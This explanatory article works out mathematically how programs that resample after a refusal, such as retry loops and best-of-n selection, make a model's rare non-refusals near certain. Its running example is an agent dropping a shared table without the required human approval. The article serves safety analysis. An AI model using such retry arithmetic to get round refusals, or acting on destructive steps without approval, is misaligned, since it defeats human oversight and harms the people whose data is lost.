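# How repeated sampling turns a language model's rare non-refusals into likely ones

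## What happens when a program asks a model again after a refusal?

A language model takes a text, called the prompt, and assigns a probability to every possible continuation. Software produces an answer by sampling, which means drawing one continuation at random, with likelier ones drawn more often. Two runs on the same prompt can give different answers. Usually only the wording differs, but sometimes the model declines a request on one draw and carries it out on the next. Many programs now call models automatically and resend a request when the reply is unusable. A program that does this often enough will eventually get an answer that the model almost never gives.

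Software samples a model's output one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. The model computes a probability for each possible next token, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again, until it draws a token that marks the end. Multiplying the probabilities of the chosen tokens gives the probability of the whole output. Adding up the probabilities of all the outputs that decline a request would give the chance of a refusal in a single draw. Nobody can list all those outputs, so evaluators estimate the chance by drawing many outputs and counting the refusals.

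Suppose that a company runs an agent pipeline, a program in which a model's outputs trigger actions without a person in between, to tidy its database. One step asks the model to drop a table, that is, to delete it with everything in it. Other teams still use the table, and the company's policy is that a human must approve the deletion of shared data. On 99 draws in 100 the model defers: it writes that the table is shared and that someone should confirm first. On the remaining draw it writes the command. The pipeline's code looks for a command, finds none in the deferral, counts the call as failed and sends the same prompt again. (The figures are invented, but they are convenient, and the same example will serve throughout.)

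The 1 in 100 chance applies to a particular combination of model, prompt and sampling settings. The most important setting is the temperature, a number the software divides the model's raw token scores by before converting them into probabilities. A temperature of 1 leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. Lower temperatures make the most likely tokens even more likely, and higher ones spread the probability more evenly. If a single token decided between deferring and deleting, with odds of 99 to 1 at temperature 1, a temperature of 0.5 would square the odds, to 9,801 to 1, and a temperature of 2 would take their square root, about 10 to 1. This is only a rough guide, because real outputs rarely depend on one token. At temperature 0 the software always takes the most likely token, so a program that asks again gets the same deferral, apart from small variations that arise on the servers.

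The random draws come from a pseudorandom number generator, which turns a starting number, called the seed, into a fixed sequence. The same seed with the same prompt and settings should reproduce the same output, at least on the same hardware. Asking again produces a new draw only if the seed changes and no cache returns the stored answer.

### Two senses of "comply"

The word "comply" is ambiguous here, because the model in the database example can comply with the request by dropping the table or with the policy by deferring, but it cannot do both. Papers on the subject often use "compliance" to mean following the request, so a high compliance rate is bad, while a lawyer or an auditor would use it to mean following the policy.

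From here on, "compliance" means compliance with the policy. A refusal is an output in which the model declines a request or defers to a human instead of acting. A noncompliant output, or non-refusal, does what the policy says to refuse. The per-sample rate, p, is the probability that one sampled output to a fixed prompt is noncompliant, so the refusal rate is 1 − p. In the example, p is 0.01.

These definitions only make sense for requests that the policy says to refuse. Models also refuse harmless requests, and someone who gets an answer to one of those on a second try hasn't bypassed the policy. The definitions also treat every output as either a refusal or a non-refusal, although a real output may comply only partly, or begin with a refusal and then comply anyway. Whoever measures p has to decide how to count such outputs.

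### The retry loop and best-of-n selection

A retry loop draws outputs one at a time and checks each, stopping when it gets a non-refusal or has drawn n outputs, its attempt budget for the request. The success rate at n attempts is the chance that at least one of n outputs is noncompliant, and it rises with n.

Developers mostly write such loops because models sometimes produce malformed output. Real Python, a programming tutorial site, explains in a lesson on one agent framework that repeating the exact same request can help because a model is not deterministic, so the program may be able to parse the next response. Temporal, whose software runs long multi-step workflows, caps the number of retries in its example of structured model output, because retries suit sporadic errors but keep failing if the model gets something wrong consistently.

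That reasoning assumes that the model normally produces valid output and fails only by accident. In the database example, the model normally defers and only sporadically outputs the deletion, so the loop discards deferrals until it gets a deletion. This can happen without any change to the code. Checking whether the model returned a command is a reasonable way to catch malformed output, but it also unintentionally rejects refusals.

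Best-of-n selection is a more general procedure in which a program draws n outputs, scores each one and keeps the highest-scoring. The selector, which does the scoring, may be a reward model (a model trained to predict which answers people prefer), a suite of software tests or a simple check. DSPy, a Python framework for building programs out of model calls, provides a version called BestOfN. The developer passes in a scoring function, a threshold and a maximum number of attempts, N, which has no default. The module runs the model up to N times at temperature 1.0, to make the outputs vary, and returns the first output whose score reaches the threshold, or the highest-scoring one if none does. Each attempt has a new "rollout ID", which, according to DSPy's *Output Refinement*, keeps the framework from reusing a cached answer.

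DSPy's own example asks for the capital of Belgium and accepts only a one-word answer: the score is 1.0 if the answer has one word and 0.0 otherwise, the threshold is 1.0 and N is 3. Replace "has one word" with "is not a refusal" and the module is a retry loop. The equivalence holds in general:

- If all n draws are refusals, every score is 0, and best-of-n has nothing to return but a refusal. The retry loop has run out of budget at the same point.
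- If at least one draw is a non-refusal, it scores 1 and beats every refusal, so best-of-n returns a non-refusal. The retry loop returns one too, namely the first it met.

A retry loop of up to n attempts is best-of-n selection with a score of 1 for any non-refusal and 0 for a refusal. When several draws score 1, best-of-n needs a rule for ties. If it keeps the earliest, the two programs return the same output. If it picks among the tied outputs at random, the output may differ, but as long as the draws are independent, each possible output is equally likely under both programs. The loop stops at the first non-refusal, while plain best-of-n always generates n outputs.

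Other selectors may not behave this way. A reward model might score a careful deferral higher than a reckless deletion, and then drawing more outputs would make the deletion rarer. How far selection can move a model from its base distribution, the distribution of outputs when sampled once, depends on both n and the selector.

A system is corrigible if it lets people stop or correct it. A model that leaves a destructive decision to a human is corrigible in a small, practical way. A retry loop can make the whole system lose this property without changing the model, so a refusal rate measured on single outputs is not enough to tell whether the deployed system will wait for the human.

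### What current frameworks do with a refusal

OpenAI's Agents SDK, a library for building agents, used to behave very much like the database example. According to the release notes for version 0.15.0, if the developer had asked for structured output (an answer in a fixed machine-readable form) and the model refused, the SDK kept calling the model until the run reached its turn limit. A well-formed answer on any of those turns would presumably have ended the run as an ordinary success. The new version stops with a ModelRefusalError unless the developer has supplied a function to handle refusals. When an agent returned plain text, the old version passed a refusal on as an empty answer.

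The underlying interfaces do mark refusals as a distinct kind of result. According to OpenAI's developer guide *Structured Outputs*, a refusal arrives in its own field because it may not fit the format the developer specified. Anthropic's interface for its Claude models gives every response a "stop reason", and one possible value is "refusal". Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* states that such a response returns HTTP status 200, the code for success, and does not count as an error.

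Client software automatically retries requests that fail because of transient faults such as timeouts and overloaded servers. Google's Gen AI library for Python re-sends a request up to four times by default, according to Google Cloud's *Retry strategy*, and Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, retries up to ten times. A refusal doesn't trigger these retries, because the request went through and the model answered it.

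A marker makes it as easy for a developer to write a loop that samples again after a refusal as to respect the refusal, because it supplies the 0-or-1 score that a retry loop needs. The developer also can't count on the marker to catch every refusal in the sense used here. Anthropic distinguishes blocks by its classifiers, separate safety systems that can decline a request, from cases in which the model itself declines, and reports both under the same stop reason. But a response that asks for a human's approval in two polite sentences would probably carry the ordinary stop reason for a completed response. The deferral in the database example is of this kind, and the pipeline treats it as text with no command in it.

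Anthropic advises developers to retry after a refusal on a different model. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* describes an optional beta feature that does this within a single call. It passes a declined request to the model Anthropic recommends for that category of refusal, or to up to three models the developer has listed, in order. Only a decline by a safety classifier triggers it, and by default the refusal stands if Anthropic recommends no fallback for its category. Each model gets one try, so this differs from sampling one model repeatedly. Anthropic sets each model's safeguards according to its capability, so an answer from a weaker model need not break any policy. After a fallback, later requests in the conversation go straight to the substitute for about an hour, which saves paying for an attempt that the original model "would predictably" decline again. A classifier may therefore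 refuse the same request much more consistently than the 99 times in 100 in the example.

According to the same guide, as of September 2026, Anthropic charges for requests that its classifiers decline before any output if the category is biology, help with building competing AI models, or extraction of the model's reasoning. It says it does this to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards. Refusals in the cyber category are free at that stage but still count against the customer's rate limits.

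Pydantic's *Retries* distinguishes five mechanisms that people call "retrying" in Pydantic AI, a Python framework for agents. Each has its own budget or none. Two concern a model's outputs: tool retries, for a malformed or failed tool call, and output retries, for a final answer that fails validation. Both default to one retry, which allows two attempts, but a developer can set any other number.

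Pydantic's list of retry triggers does not include refusals. But if the developer requires a structured answer, a deferral written as prose will probably fail validation like any other malformed reply. The framework then adds a message to the conversation that gives the reason for the failure and ends with "Fix the errors and try again," so the retry is not quite the fresh draw from the same prompt that the Real Python lesson suggests. In the database example, that message would present the deferral to the model as a mistake. The per-sample rate on the second attempt could be higher or lower than 0.01, and one would have to measure it to know which. If the retry budget runs out, the program gets an exception named UnexpectedModelBehavior.

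Pydantic AI has a dedicated mechanism for human approval. When a tool's code signals that a call needs a person's consent, the framework treats the signal as "control flow, not errors". It ends the run and returns the pending request to the application, except in live voice-style sessions, which cannot pause. The developer has to build this signal into the tool that drops tables. A model's plain-text request for approval does not trigger the mechanism.

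The default of one retry does not limit how many outputs a program can draw during a job. A tool's counter resets to zero whenever that tool succeeds, so a tool that alternates between failure and success can fail many times in one run without exhausting a budget of 1. If the model invents a tool name, that name gets its own budget. Pydantic states that nothing in the framework re-runs a whole agent, but its separate evaluation library has an option to retry a complete task, and each repetition starts with fresh budgets. Five runs of a task with the default output budget can draw ten final answers, and a scheduler that restarts the job every night can add two more each time.

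## How many retries make a rare non-refusal near certain?

With ten draws, the pipeline in the database example has about a 9.6% chance of getting the deletion command. The chance is just over one half with 69 draws and 99% with 459. The formula behind these figures is easiest to derive from how often the loop fails.

A loop with an attempt budget of n fails to get the command only if all n outputs are refusals. Each output is a refusal with probability 1 − p. If the draws are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't change the odds of another, the probability of two refusals in a row is (1 − p) × (1 − p), and the probability of n refusals in a row is (1 − p)^n. In every other case at least one output is noncompliant, so:

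success rate at n attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^n

In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) derive the same expression in the same way for a model's repeated attempts at a single problem.

The formula assumes that p is the same on every draw and that the draws are independent. A developer can break both assumptions without noticing. For example, Pydantic AI's correction message can change p, and leaving failed attempts in the conversation lets each one influence the next. In *Why Retrying Fails*, Yang (2026) applied the formula to a coding agent that solved 76.1% of its tasks on the first attempt. The formula predicts 98.6% within three attempts, but the agent's developer reported 81.2%. Yang attributes the gap to the failed attempts left in the context, although a mixture of easy and hard tasks would also produce one. The calculations here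 take both assumptions as given and treat p as known, and the next section examines how far the assumptions hold for refusals.

### From 1% to near certainty

To find how many attempts give a chosen success rate S, set (1 − p)^n equal to 1 − S and take natural logarithms:

n = ln(1 − S) / ln(1 − p)

In the database example, p is 0.01, and ln(0.99) is about −0.01005. For a 50% chance of success, dividing ln(0.5), about −0.693, by ln(0.99) gives 68.97, so the loop needs 69 attempts. It needs 299 for 95% and 459 for 99%. If each call takes two seconds, 459 calls take about 15 minutes.

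Every 69 further attempts halve the chance that the loop has met only refusals. But past refusals don't make later attempts more likely to succeed. If the pipeline has already drawn 200 deferrals, its chance of getting the command in the next 100 draws is 63.4%, the same as at the start.

The timing of the draws doesn't matter either, because the n in the formula is the total number of draws for the request over all runs. Suppose the pipeline makes only two draws per run, and a scheduler restarts it every night until the job is done. Each run has only about a 2% chance of dropping the table, but the chance that at least one run has dropped it is just over 50% after 35 nights and 95% after 150.

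The table gives the success rate for four per-sample rates and five budgets.

| Per-sample rate p | n = 1 | n = 10 | n = 100 | n = 1,000 | n = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 65.1% | 99.997% | over 99.999% | over 99.999% |
| 1% | 1% | 9.6% | 63.4% | 99.996% | over 99.999% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63.2% | 99.995% |
| 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63.2% |

The values along each diagonal are nearly the same because, for small p, the success rate depends almost entirely on n × p, the average number of noncompliant outputs among n draws. This holds because ln(1 − p) is very close to −p when p is small, so (1 − p)^n is very close to e^(−np), where e is about 2.718.

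As a rule of thumb, at n = 1/p attempts the chance of nothing but refusals is about 1/e, or 37%, so the success rate is about 63%. At n = 3/p, the chance of nothing but refusals is about 1/e³, or 5%, so the success rate is about 95%. In the database example, these are 100 and 300 attempts, with exact success rates of 63.4% and 95.1%.

While n × p is well below 1, the chance of at least one success is roughly n × p, so ten attempts at 0.1% give about 1%. This approximation fails as n × p approaches 1. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that receives a million queries a day, each with at least a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful output. A footnote in the paper says the model would produce at least one harmful output a day on average, and it approximates 1 − (1 − p)^n as n × p, which is 1. The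 average is right, but if each query's chance is exactly one in a million, the chance of at least one harmful output in a day is about 63%. About 37% of days would have no harmful output, another 37% would have one, and the rest would have two or more.

The right-hand columns of the table matter in practice. Angell and colleagues put 313 harmful requests, without any jailbreak, to five small and medium-sized open models that their developers had trained for safety. They took one output per request at temperature 0, then drew 10,000 outputs per request at temperature 1. A separate judge model decided which outputs were harmful. The share of requests with at least one harmful output rose from 1.6% to 74.0% for Llama-3.1-8B, from 1.0% to 27.1% for Phi-4, and from 0.3% to 17.9% for Olmo-3-7B.

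If each sample has a 0.01% chance of being harmful, a request has a 63% chance of yielding at least one harmful output in 10,000 samples, so many of the requests that looked safe at first probably had rates around that high or higher. The change in temperature may account for some of the rise. The judge's mistakes also add up over repeated samples. A judge that wrongly flagged one harmless output in 10,000 would flag at least one for 63% of requests, even if the model never produced anything harmful.

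### How low the per-sample rate has to be

A developer who knows the attempt budget can turn the formula round and ask what refusal rate the model needs:

p = 1 − (1 − S)^(1/n)

To hold the success rate at 1,000 attempts below 1%, p has to be about 0.001%, or one in 100,000. The model must refuse 99.999% of the time. Because p is roughly S/n when S is small, the requirement tightens in proportion to the budget. A refusal rate of 99.9% is enough to stay below 1% at ten attempts, 99.99% at a hundred and 99.999% at a thousand. (Even to confirm a rate of one in 100,000 by plain sampling, evaluators would need hundreds of thousands of outputs, so they look for ways to predict it from fewer.)

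Even if the developer only wants a 50% chance that all 1,000 attempts are refused, the model must still refuse about 99.93% of the time.

Gradual improvements to the model therefore give little protection against a program that keeps retrying. Suppose that further training halves p in the database example, from 1% to 0.5%. An evaluation that draws one output per prompt would record half as many failures, but the retry loop would only need about twice as many attempts: 139 instead of 69 to reach a 50% chance of success, 598 instead of 299 to reach 95%, and 919 instead of 459 to reach 99%. If the loop still stops after 300 attempts, its success rate falls from 95% to 78%. Reducing p tenfold, from 1% to 0.1%, would lower the success rate to 26%.

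Training has to halve the model's non-refusal rate on this prompt, while a developer can cancel that gain by raising the loop's retry limit and accepting a longer wait. The developer might even do this unintentionally, by raising the limit after an unrelated outage.

### How many draws the loop makes on average

A retry loop stops at the first non-refusal, so it usually makes fewer draws than its budget allows. It always makes the first draw. It makes the second only if the first was a refusal, with probability 1 − p, and the third only if the first two were refusals, with probability (1 − p)^2. Adding these probabilities up to the nth draw gives the expected number of draws:

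expected draws = (1 − (1 − p)^n) / p

If each independent draw has a 1% chance of being a non-refusal, a loop that stops at the first non-refusal or after 100 draws takes about 63 draws on average. This is the 0.634 chance of at least one non-refusal in 100 draws, divided by 0.01. The loop averages about 42 draws when it succeeds and takes all 100 when it fails.

Without a cap on retries, the expected number of draws until the first non-refusal is 1/p, or 100 in this case. *Notes on Randomized Algorithms* (2020) derives this for any procedure that a program reruns until it works. The program always runs once, and with probability 1 − p that run fails and the same expected number of runs remains. So the expected number E satisfies E = 1 + (1 − p) × E, which gives E = 1/p. The average of 100 is higher than the 69 draws at which success becomes more likely than not, because a few very long streaks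 of refusals raise it.

The numerator in the capped formula is the success rate, so the success rate equals p times the expected number of draws. When p is high enough, raising the cap can therefore increase the success rate while adding few draws on average. At p = 1%, raising the cap from 300 to 1,000 draws lifts the success rate from 95.1% to 99.996%, while the average number of draws goes from about 95 to 100. A developer who tracks only average spending would hardly notice the change. At p = 0.01%, a cap of 1,000 leads to about 952 draws on average, and the loop gets a non-refusal only 9.5% of the time.

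*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) estimated the expected number of queries before a model first carries out a harmful request. Larsen ran 876 such requests through four open models of 7 to 12 billion parameters, with 20 combinations of temperature and random seed for each. Among the request-model pairs with at least one full non-refusal, the median was 2 queries, and 69% of them had one within 5 queries.

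Those figures cover only 454 of the 3,504 pairs. With 20 outputs per pair, the lowest rate above zero that Larsen could record was 1 in 20, or an expected 20 queries. The method also misses most rare non-refusals. A request with a p of 1% would produce none in 20 draws about 82% of the time, and so would drop out of the calculation. The median of 2 describes requests whose 20 outputs included both refusals and non-refusals, and it is a poor guide to a request like the one in the database example.

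### Several refusals in a row

Many agent tasks contain more than one point at which the model might refuse. Suppose that the clean-up involves five shared tables, the pipeline asks for each deletion in turn, and the model defers 99 times in 100 on each. If the pipeline retries each step separately with its own budget of n, and gives up when any step runs out, the probability that it gets past m refusals is:

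(1 − (1 − p)^n)^m

With 300 attempts per step, each step succeeds 95.1% of the time, and all five succeed about 78% of the time. Without retries, the chance of all five succeeding would be 0.01 to the fifth power, or one in ten billion.

Separate retries make the difference because they let the pipeline collect successes one at a time. A stricter pipeline might drop nothing until it has all five commands, and discard the commands it has collected and start again after any deferral. Each complete run would have a one-in-ten-billion chance of success, so 300 runs would have about a three-in-100-million chance of at least one success. Reaching a 50% chance would take almost seven billion runs. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, study this contrast for mathematical reasoning, where the aim is to keep correct intermediate work.

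The product formula doesn't require the steps to be independent. Liu and colleagues prove a lower bound that reduces to the formula when the program never accepts a wrong result. Their bound requires only a minimum acceptance rate at each step, whatever correct results came before. In the database example, the model may well answer differently about the second table once the conversation shows that the first is gone. As long as p stays at 1% or more at every step, the chance of getting through all five is at least 78%. If earlier deletions made the model more cautious and p fell below 1%, that chance could be lower.

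Longer tasks require few extra attempts per step. To get past five refusals with 95% probability, the pipeline needs 457 attempts for each, compared with 299 for a single refusal. For fifty refusals it needs 685 each. Liu and colleagues give a sufficient number of attempts per step, which in the notation used here is (1/p) × ln(m/δ), where m is the number of steps and δ is the acceptable probability of failure. This number grows with the logarithm of m and comes to 461 for five refusals and 691 for fifty.

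The pipeline also leaves most of its budget unused on average. Five steps with up to 300 attempts each allow 1,500 attempts, but the expected number is about 431, because most steps finish early and the task ends if any step uses up its attempts. Liu and colleagues give a similar example with 100 steps, a cap of 12 attempts per step and a 50% chance of rejection on each attempt. The cap allows 1,200 attempts, but the expected number is below 200.

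All of this assumes that the program can tell a refusal from a non-refusal. *Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines the effect of an evaluator's mistakes on robots that retry each physical action until the evaluator judges it successful. With a perfect evaluator, the paper's formula for one step is the one derived above. If the evaluator judges each attempt correctly with a probability α below 1, the chance that a step ends in a true success approaches a ceiling below 1, however many retries are allowed.

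For rare non-refusals that ceiling is low. If p = 1% and the check is right 99% of the time, each draw has a 0.01 × 0.99 chance of being a real deletion command that the check accepts, and an equal 0.99 × 0.01 chance of being a deferral that the check mistakes for a command. Half the outputs the loop accepts are therefore deferrals, so the success rate can't exceed 50% for one step or about 3% across five. A check that is right 99.9% of the time raises these ceilings to 91% and 62%.

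The kind of error matters as well as its frequency. In the database example, the pipeline looks for a command and almost never finds one in a polite deferral, so the formula for a perfect check is a good approximation. A program that retries only on replies marked as refusals would probably miss such deferrals and accept the first reply, which is a request for someone to confirm 99 times in 100.

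## Do models refuse at random, and are repeated attempts independent?

When evaluators sent models the same request repeatedly, most requests got the same verdict every time. Estimates of the share that got mixed verdicts range from about 2% to 38%, depending on the models, the temperature and the rule for labeling answers. Whether 300 retries behave like 300 independent draws often depends more on how the program sends them than on the model.

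### How often identical prompts get mixed answers

Larsen sampled 20 answers from each model to each of the 876 harmful requests described earlier, using five random seeds at each of four temperatures from 0 to 1. A judge model labeled every answer as a refusal, a partial answer or a full one. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the requests received more than one label. Many of these requests received only refusals and hedged partial answers. Counting partial answers as refusals lowers the average share of requests with mixed labels from 24.9% to 11.4%, while counting them as non-refusals lowers it to 17.8%.

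The mixed answers clustered by topic. Larsen called a request unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 answers agreed, and 89% of the 112 copyright-related requests were unstable, compared with none of the 15 about self-harm. So a model that fully answers 5% of a test set may have a near-zero chance of fully answering most requests and a chance near one half for a few, rather than a 5% chance for each.

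Higher temperatures mostly produce more mixing. Across the five seeds at a single temperature, 5% to 12% of requests were mixed at temperature 0 and 13% to 24% at temperature 1. In *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, Howard, Su and colleagues (2026) tested seven open models on 2,650 prompts at temperatures up to 2.0. They kept the prompts that a model refused at temperature 0 and sampled each one ten times. On average, 91.9% of samples were refusals, but 14.5% to 38.2% of the prompts got at least one coherent non-refusal in ten samples.

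The pattern has exceptions. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, sent about 90 prompts to four models, 100 times each at temperature 0, 50 times at 0.5 and 20 times at 0.8. For OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B, the failure rate fell from about 8% at temperature 0 to about 3% at 0.8. But Broadwater counted gibberish as a failure, and it made up 6.1% of that model's outputs at temperature 0, so the drop is weak evidence about its refusals. For all four models, fewer prompts had no failures across 100 repeats than across three.

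Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, gave 7,664 prompts once to each of six commercial models, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Jordan then took the prompts each model had refused, left out the openly harmful ones, and asked the model each remaining prompt four more times in fresh conversations. The share of these prompts that got mixed answers ranged from 1.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 15.0% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and was 10.1% for Opus 5.

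Those figures depend heavily on how the answers were labeled. Jordan counted an answer only when two judge models agreed on its label, and they disagreed most on borderline answers. Other defensible rules gave GPT-5.6 Sol a share from 1.1% to 29.1%, and the most permissive rule gave all six models shares between 21.8% and 34.5%. Jordan advises reading the shares as orders of magnitude and not using them to rank models. Most of the prompts came from collections of harmless requests, so a changed answer usually broke no policy. The experiment is therefore much better evidence of how random refusals are than of how often safety training fails.

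Four, ten or 20 draws per prompt would usually produce only refusals from the model in the database example, whose p is 1%. Four draws would include a non-refusal only about 4% of the time, and 20 draws 18%. Broadwater's 100 draws would include one about 63% of the time. The measured shares describe requests on which the model's response often varies between refusal and non-refusal, and they give no useful upper limit on how many other requests have a p of 1% or 0.1%.

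### Can the chance be exactly zero?

If the software samples from the model's full vocabulary, every possible output has a positive probability in principle. The software turns the model's token scores into probabilities with an exponential function, which is always positive, and the probability of a whole output is the product of its token probabilities. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) calculates a refusal probability by adding up these products for a fixed list of refusals. The per-sample rate p is the same kind of sum over every noncompliant output. Some deletion command is always among them, so p is positive in principle, though computers round extremely small probabilities to zero.

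*On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* (Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay, 2026) models common safety training as making harmful outputs less likely without making any of them impossible. This is a modeling choice, not a measured result. Even if it is accurate, a retry loop may still be unlikely to produce a given harmful output. If each attempt has a one-in-a-trillion chance of success, a billion attempts have about a 0.1% chance of succeeding at least once.

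Many programs sample from only part of the vocabulary. Top-k sampling keeps the k most likely tokens at each step. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to a threshold such as 0.95 (this p is unrelated to the per-sample rate). Both methods discard the other tokens and rescale the remaining probabilities, so a discarded token has a probability of exactly zero at that step.

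Suppose that in the database example the first token determines whether the model defers or issues the command, with a 99% chance of deferral and a 1% chance of the command. With a top-p threshold of 0.95, the software keeps only the deferral token, so p drops from 1% to exactly 0 and no number of retries will produce the command. Raising the temperature to 2 lowers the odds of deferral from 99 to 1 to about 10 to 1, which gives the deferral token a 91% share. If the software applies the temperature before the cut-off, as many implementations do, that share is below the threshold, so the software also keeps the command token and p rises from 0 to about 9%.

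For p to be exactly zero, the cut-off has to block every route to a noncompliant output. A model can begin a deferral and then write the command anyway, and each token gives it another chance to switch. Howard and colleagues used a cut-off method for every model they tested and still saw non-refusals at a temperature of 2. Larsen switched off top-p and top-k, so a developer who uses them might see fewer mixed answers than Larsen did.

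A developer can't distinguish a non-refusal probability of zero from a tiny one by sampling alone. After 300 refusals in a row, they can rule out a probability above about 1% with 95% confidence, but not a lower one.

### What a refusal does to the next attempt

The basic formula multiplies the same factor, 1 − p, once for each attempt. A more general version works whether or not the attempts are independent. Let p₁ be the chance that the first attempt is noncompliant, p₂ the chance that the second one is, given that the first was a refusal, and so on, each time given that every earlier attempt was a refusal. Then:

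success rate at n attempts = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)...(1 − pₙ)

If a refusal doesn't affect later attempts, all the factors are equal and this reduces to the basic formula. Otherwise, the result depends on whether a refusal lowers or raises the chance of a non-refusal on the next attempt.

With a cached answer, or with greedy decoding (sampling at temperature 0), the chance drops to nearly zero, because every attempt returns the first answer and 300 attempts are no more likely to succeed than one. This protects the table if the first answer is a deferral, but if it is the command, the loop succeeds at once.

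Greedy decoding doesn't always give the same answer, however. In Larsen's tests, all five greedy answers were byte-for-byte identical for 73.4% of prompts with Llama 3.1 8B but only 17.6% with Qwen 2.5 7B. The likely cause is rounding. Servers process requests in batches, and the make-up of a batch slightly changes the order of the arithmetic. When the top two tokens have nearly equal scores, a rounding error can change which one is chosen.

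A change in a model's wording seldom changes whether it refuses. Kadadekar (2026), in *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, ran the same prompts at temperature 0 in different batches on three small models. An automatic scorer flagged changes in 0.51% of the safety results. Kadadekar checked 63 candidates by hand and found only 17 real changes of behavior, which puts the corrected rate at about 0.16%. Kadadekar also retested 55 results that had changed before, using vLLM, a widely used program for serving models, and 22 changed again. None changed with a vLLM setting that makes the arithmetic independent of the batch. Across a set of 15 models, 159 answers switched from non-refusal to refusal and 81 switched from refusal to non-refusal.

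Retries at temperature 0 can therefore produce different outputs, but not with a fixed probability p. If two tokens nearly tie, the output may flip whenever the server's load changes, while the output for another prompt may never flip.

Howard and colleagues designed a method that makes retries repeat a refusal. Before sampling at a high temperature, it generates the start of the greedy answer. If this matches a known refusal opening, the method completes the greedy answer and returns it. The check depends only on the prompt, so asking again gets the same refusal. The share of refused prompts with at least one non-refusal in ten samples fell from between 14.5% and 38.2% to between 1.5% and 11.9%. The remaining non-refusals come mostly from prompts whose greedy refusal has an unusual opening. The check misses these on every retry, so the model samples its answers as usual.

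Leaving earlier refusals in the conversation can raise or lower p. Jordan measured this with 60 opinion questions that models often decline, asking each one ten times alone and ten times after the model had refused an unrelated request. The earlier refusal raised the share of answered questions from 27.2% to 44.0% for Claude Opus 5, but lowered it from 30.8% to 0.3% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and from 26.2% to 0.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. In a retry loop, the earlier refusal would be of the same request, which might have a stronger or different effect.

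Even a modest shift in the chance of success per attempt matters over many attempts. Suppose the pipeline keeps its deferrals in the conversation, and after the first one the chance per attempt falls from 1% to 0.1% and stays there. The chance of at least one success in 300 attempts is then about 27%, compared with 95% if the chance per attempt had stayed at 1%. If it had risen to 2% instead, the chance of at least one success would be 99.8%.

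Rewording the request gives each attempt its own p, because a model may treat two versions of the same request quite differently. *Watermark Claims Under Test* (2026) describes a case in which Claude Fable 5.1 refused none of the requests in one layout and 44% of them in another, although the content was identical. If each wording's p is drawn at random and independently, the attempts stay independent and the basic formula holds with the average p. Real rewordings share a subject, so they usually fall between this case and that of a single fixed p.

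### When all the attempts share a cause

The provider's classifier may decide before the model produces anything. On Jordan's 7,664 prompts, it stopped Opus 5 in 794 cases, and the model itself wrote 790 refusals. The Fable 5.1 refusals in *Watermark Claims Under Test* came back with a stop reason and no text, and the difference between the two layouts suggests, but doesn't prove, that the prompt alone triggers the decision. In some runs, the refusals covered whole groups of requests with the same context. In others, they were spread unevenly over all the contexts, so requests with the same context weren't always all refused or all answered.

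Refusals of different requests can also have a common cause. *GlobeBench* (2026), a test of how well models simulate software environments and games in text, recorded 3,696 refusals by four Claude models, and 99.4% of them cited the same restriction on cyber content. Fable 5.1 refused 374 of 526 items about code but only 11 of 334 about games. If a pipeline sends hundreds of similar requests to such a model, nearly all of them may fail or nearly all may go through.

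The system prompt, the standing instructions that come before every request in a session, can do the same. Suppose each session of the database pipeline loads a page of notes into its system prompt. In half the sessions, the page names the teams using the table and the model always defers, so p is 0, or close enough that 300 attempts make no difference. In the other half, the page doesn't include the names, and p is 2% on every attempt. Averaged over sessions, p is 1%, as before.

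| Attempts in one session | Every session at p = 1% | Half at p = 2%, half at p = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 9.1% |
| 100 | 63.4% | 43.4% |
| 300 | 95.1% | 49.9% |
| 1,000 | 99.996% | 50.0% |

Suppose each attempt has a 2% chance of getting the command in half the sessions and no chance in the other half. With 300 attempts per session, the loop almost always succeeds in the first group and never in the second, so it succeeds in about half of all sessions. The formula gives 95% at the average rate of 1%. It overstates the success rate whenever all the attempts in a session share one p but p differs between sessions. Here, raising p from 1% to 2% in half the sessions adds less than five percentage points to their success rate, because success was already likely, while lowering p to 0 in the other half removes all 95 points.

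In the split case, past deferrals also change the estimated chance that later attempts will succeed. If p is 1% in every session, a loop still has a 63.4% chance of getting the command within the next 100 attempts after 200 deferrals. In the split case, a session with 200 deferrals very likely has a p of 0, so the chance is about 1.5%.

If the scheduler instead starts a new session each night for 150 nights, makes two attempts in each, and each session has an even chance of loading either page, at least one of the 300 attempts succeeds about 95% of the time. Here, 300 attempts in one session are much safer than 300 spread over 150 sessions. The claim that only the total number of draws matters, and not their timing, assumes that p never changes.

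### What a developer should record

The easiest check is to count how many of the n responses are distinct. If 300 calls returned one text, the responses probably came from a cache or near-deterministic decoding, and the loop made about one draw. The count is needed even with settings meant to make outputs deterministic, because they don't always do so. *Non-Determinism of “Deterministic” LLM System Settings in Hosted Environments* (2025) ran five hosted models ten times on eight tasks with such settings. None gave the same outputs consistently, and accuracy varied by up to 15% between runs. The study proposes two agreement rates, one for the raw text and one for the answer extracted from it. For refusals, that means counting distinct texts and distinct decisions separately, since responses can be worded differently and still all be deferrals.

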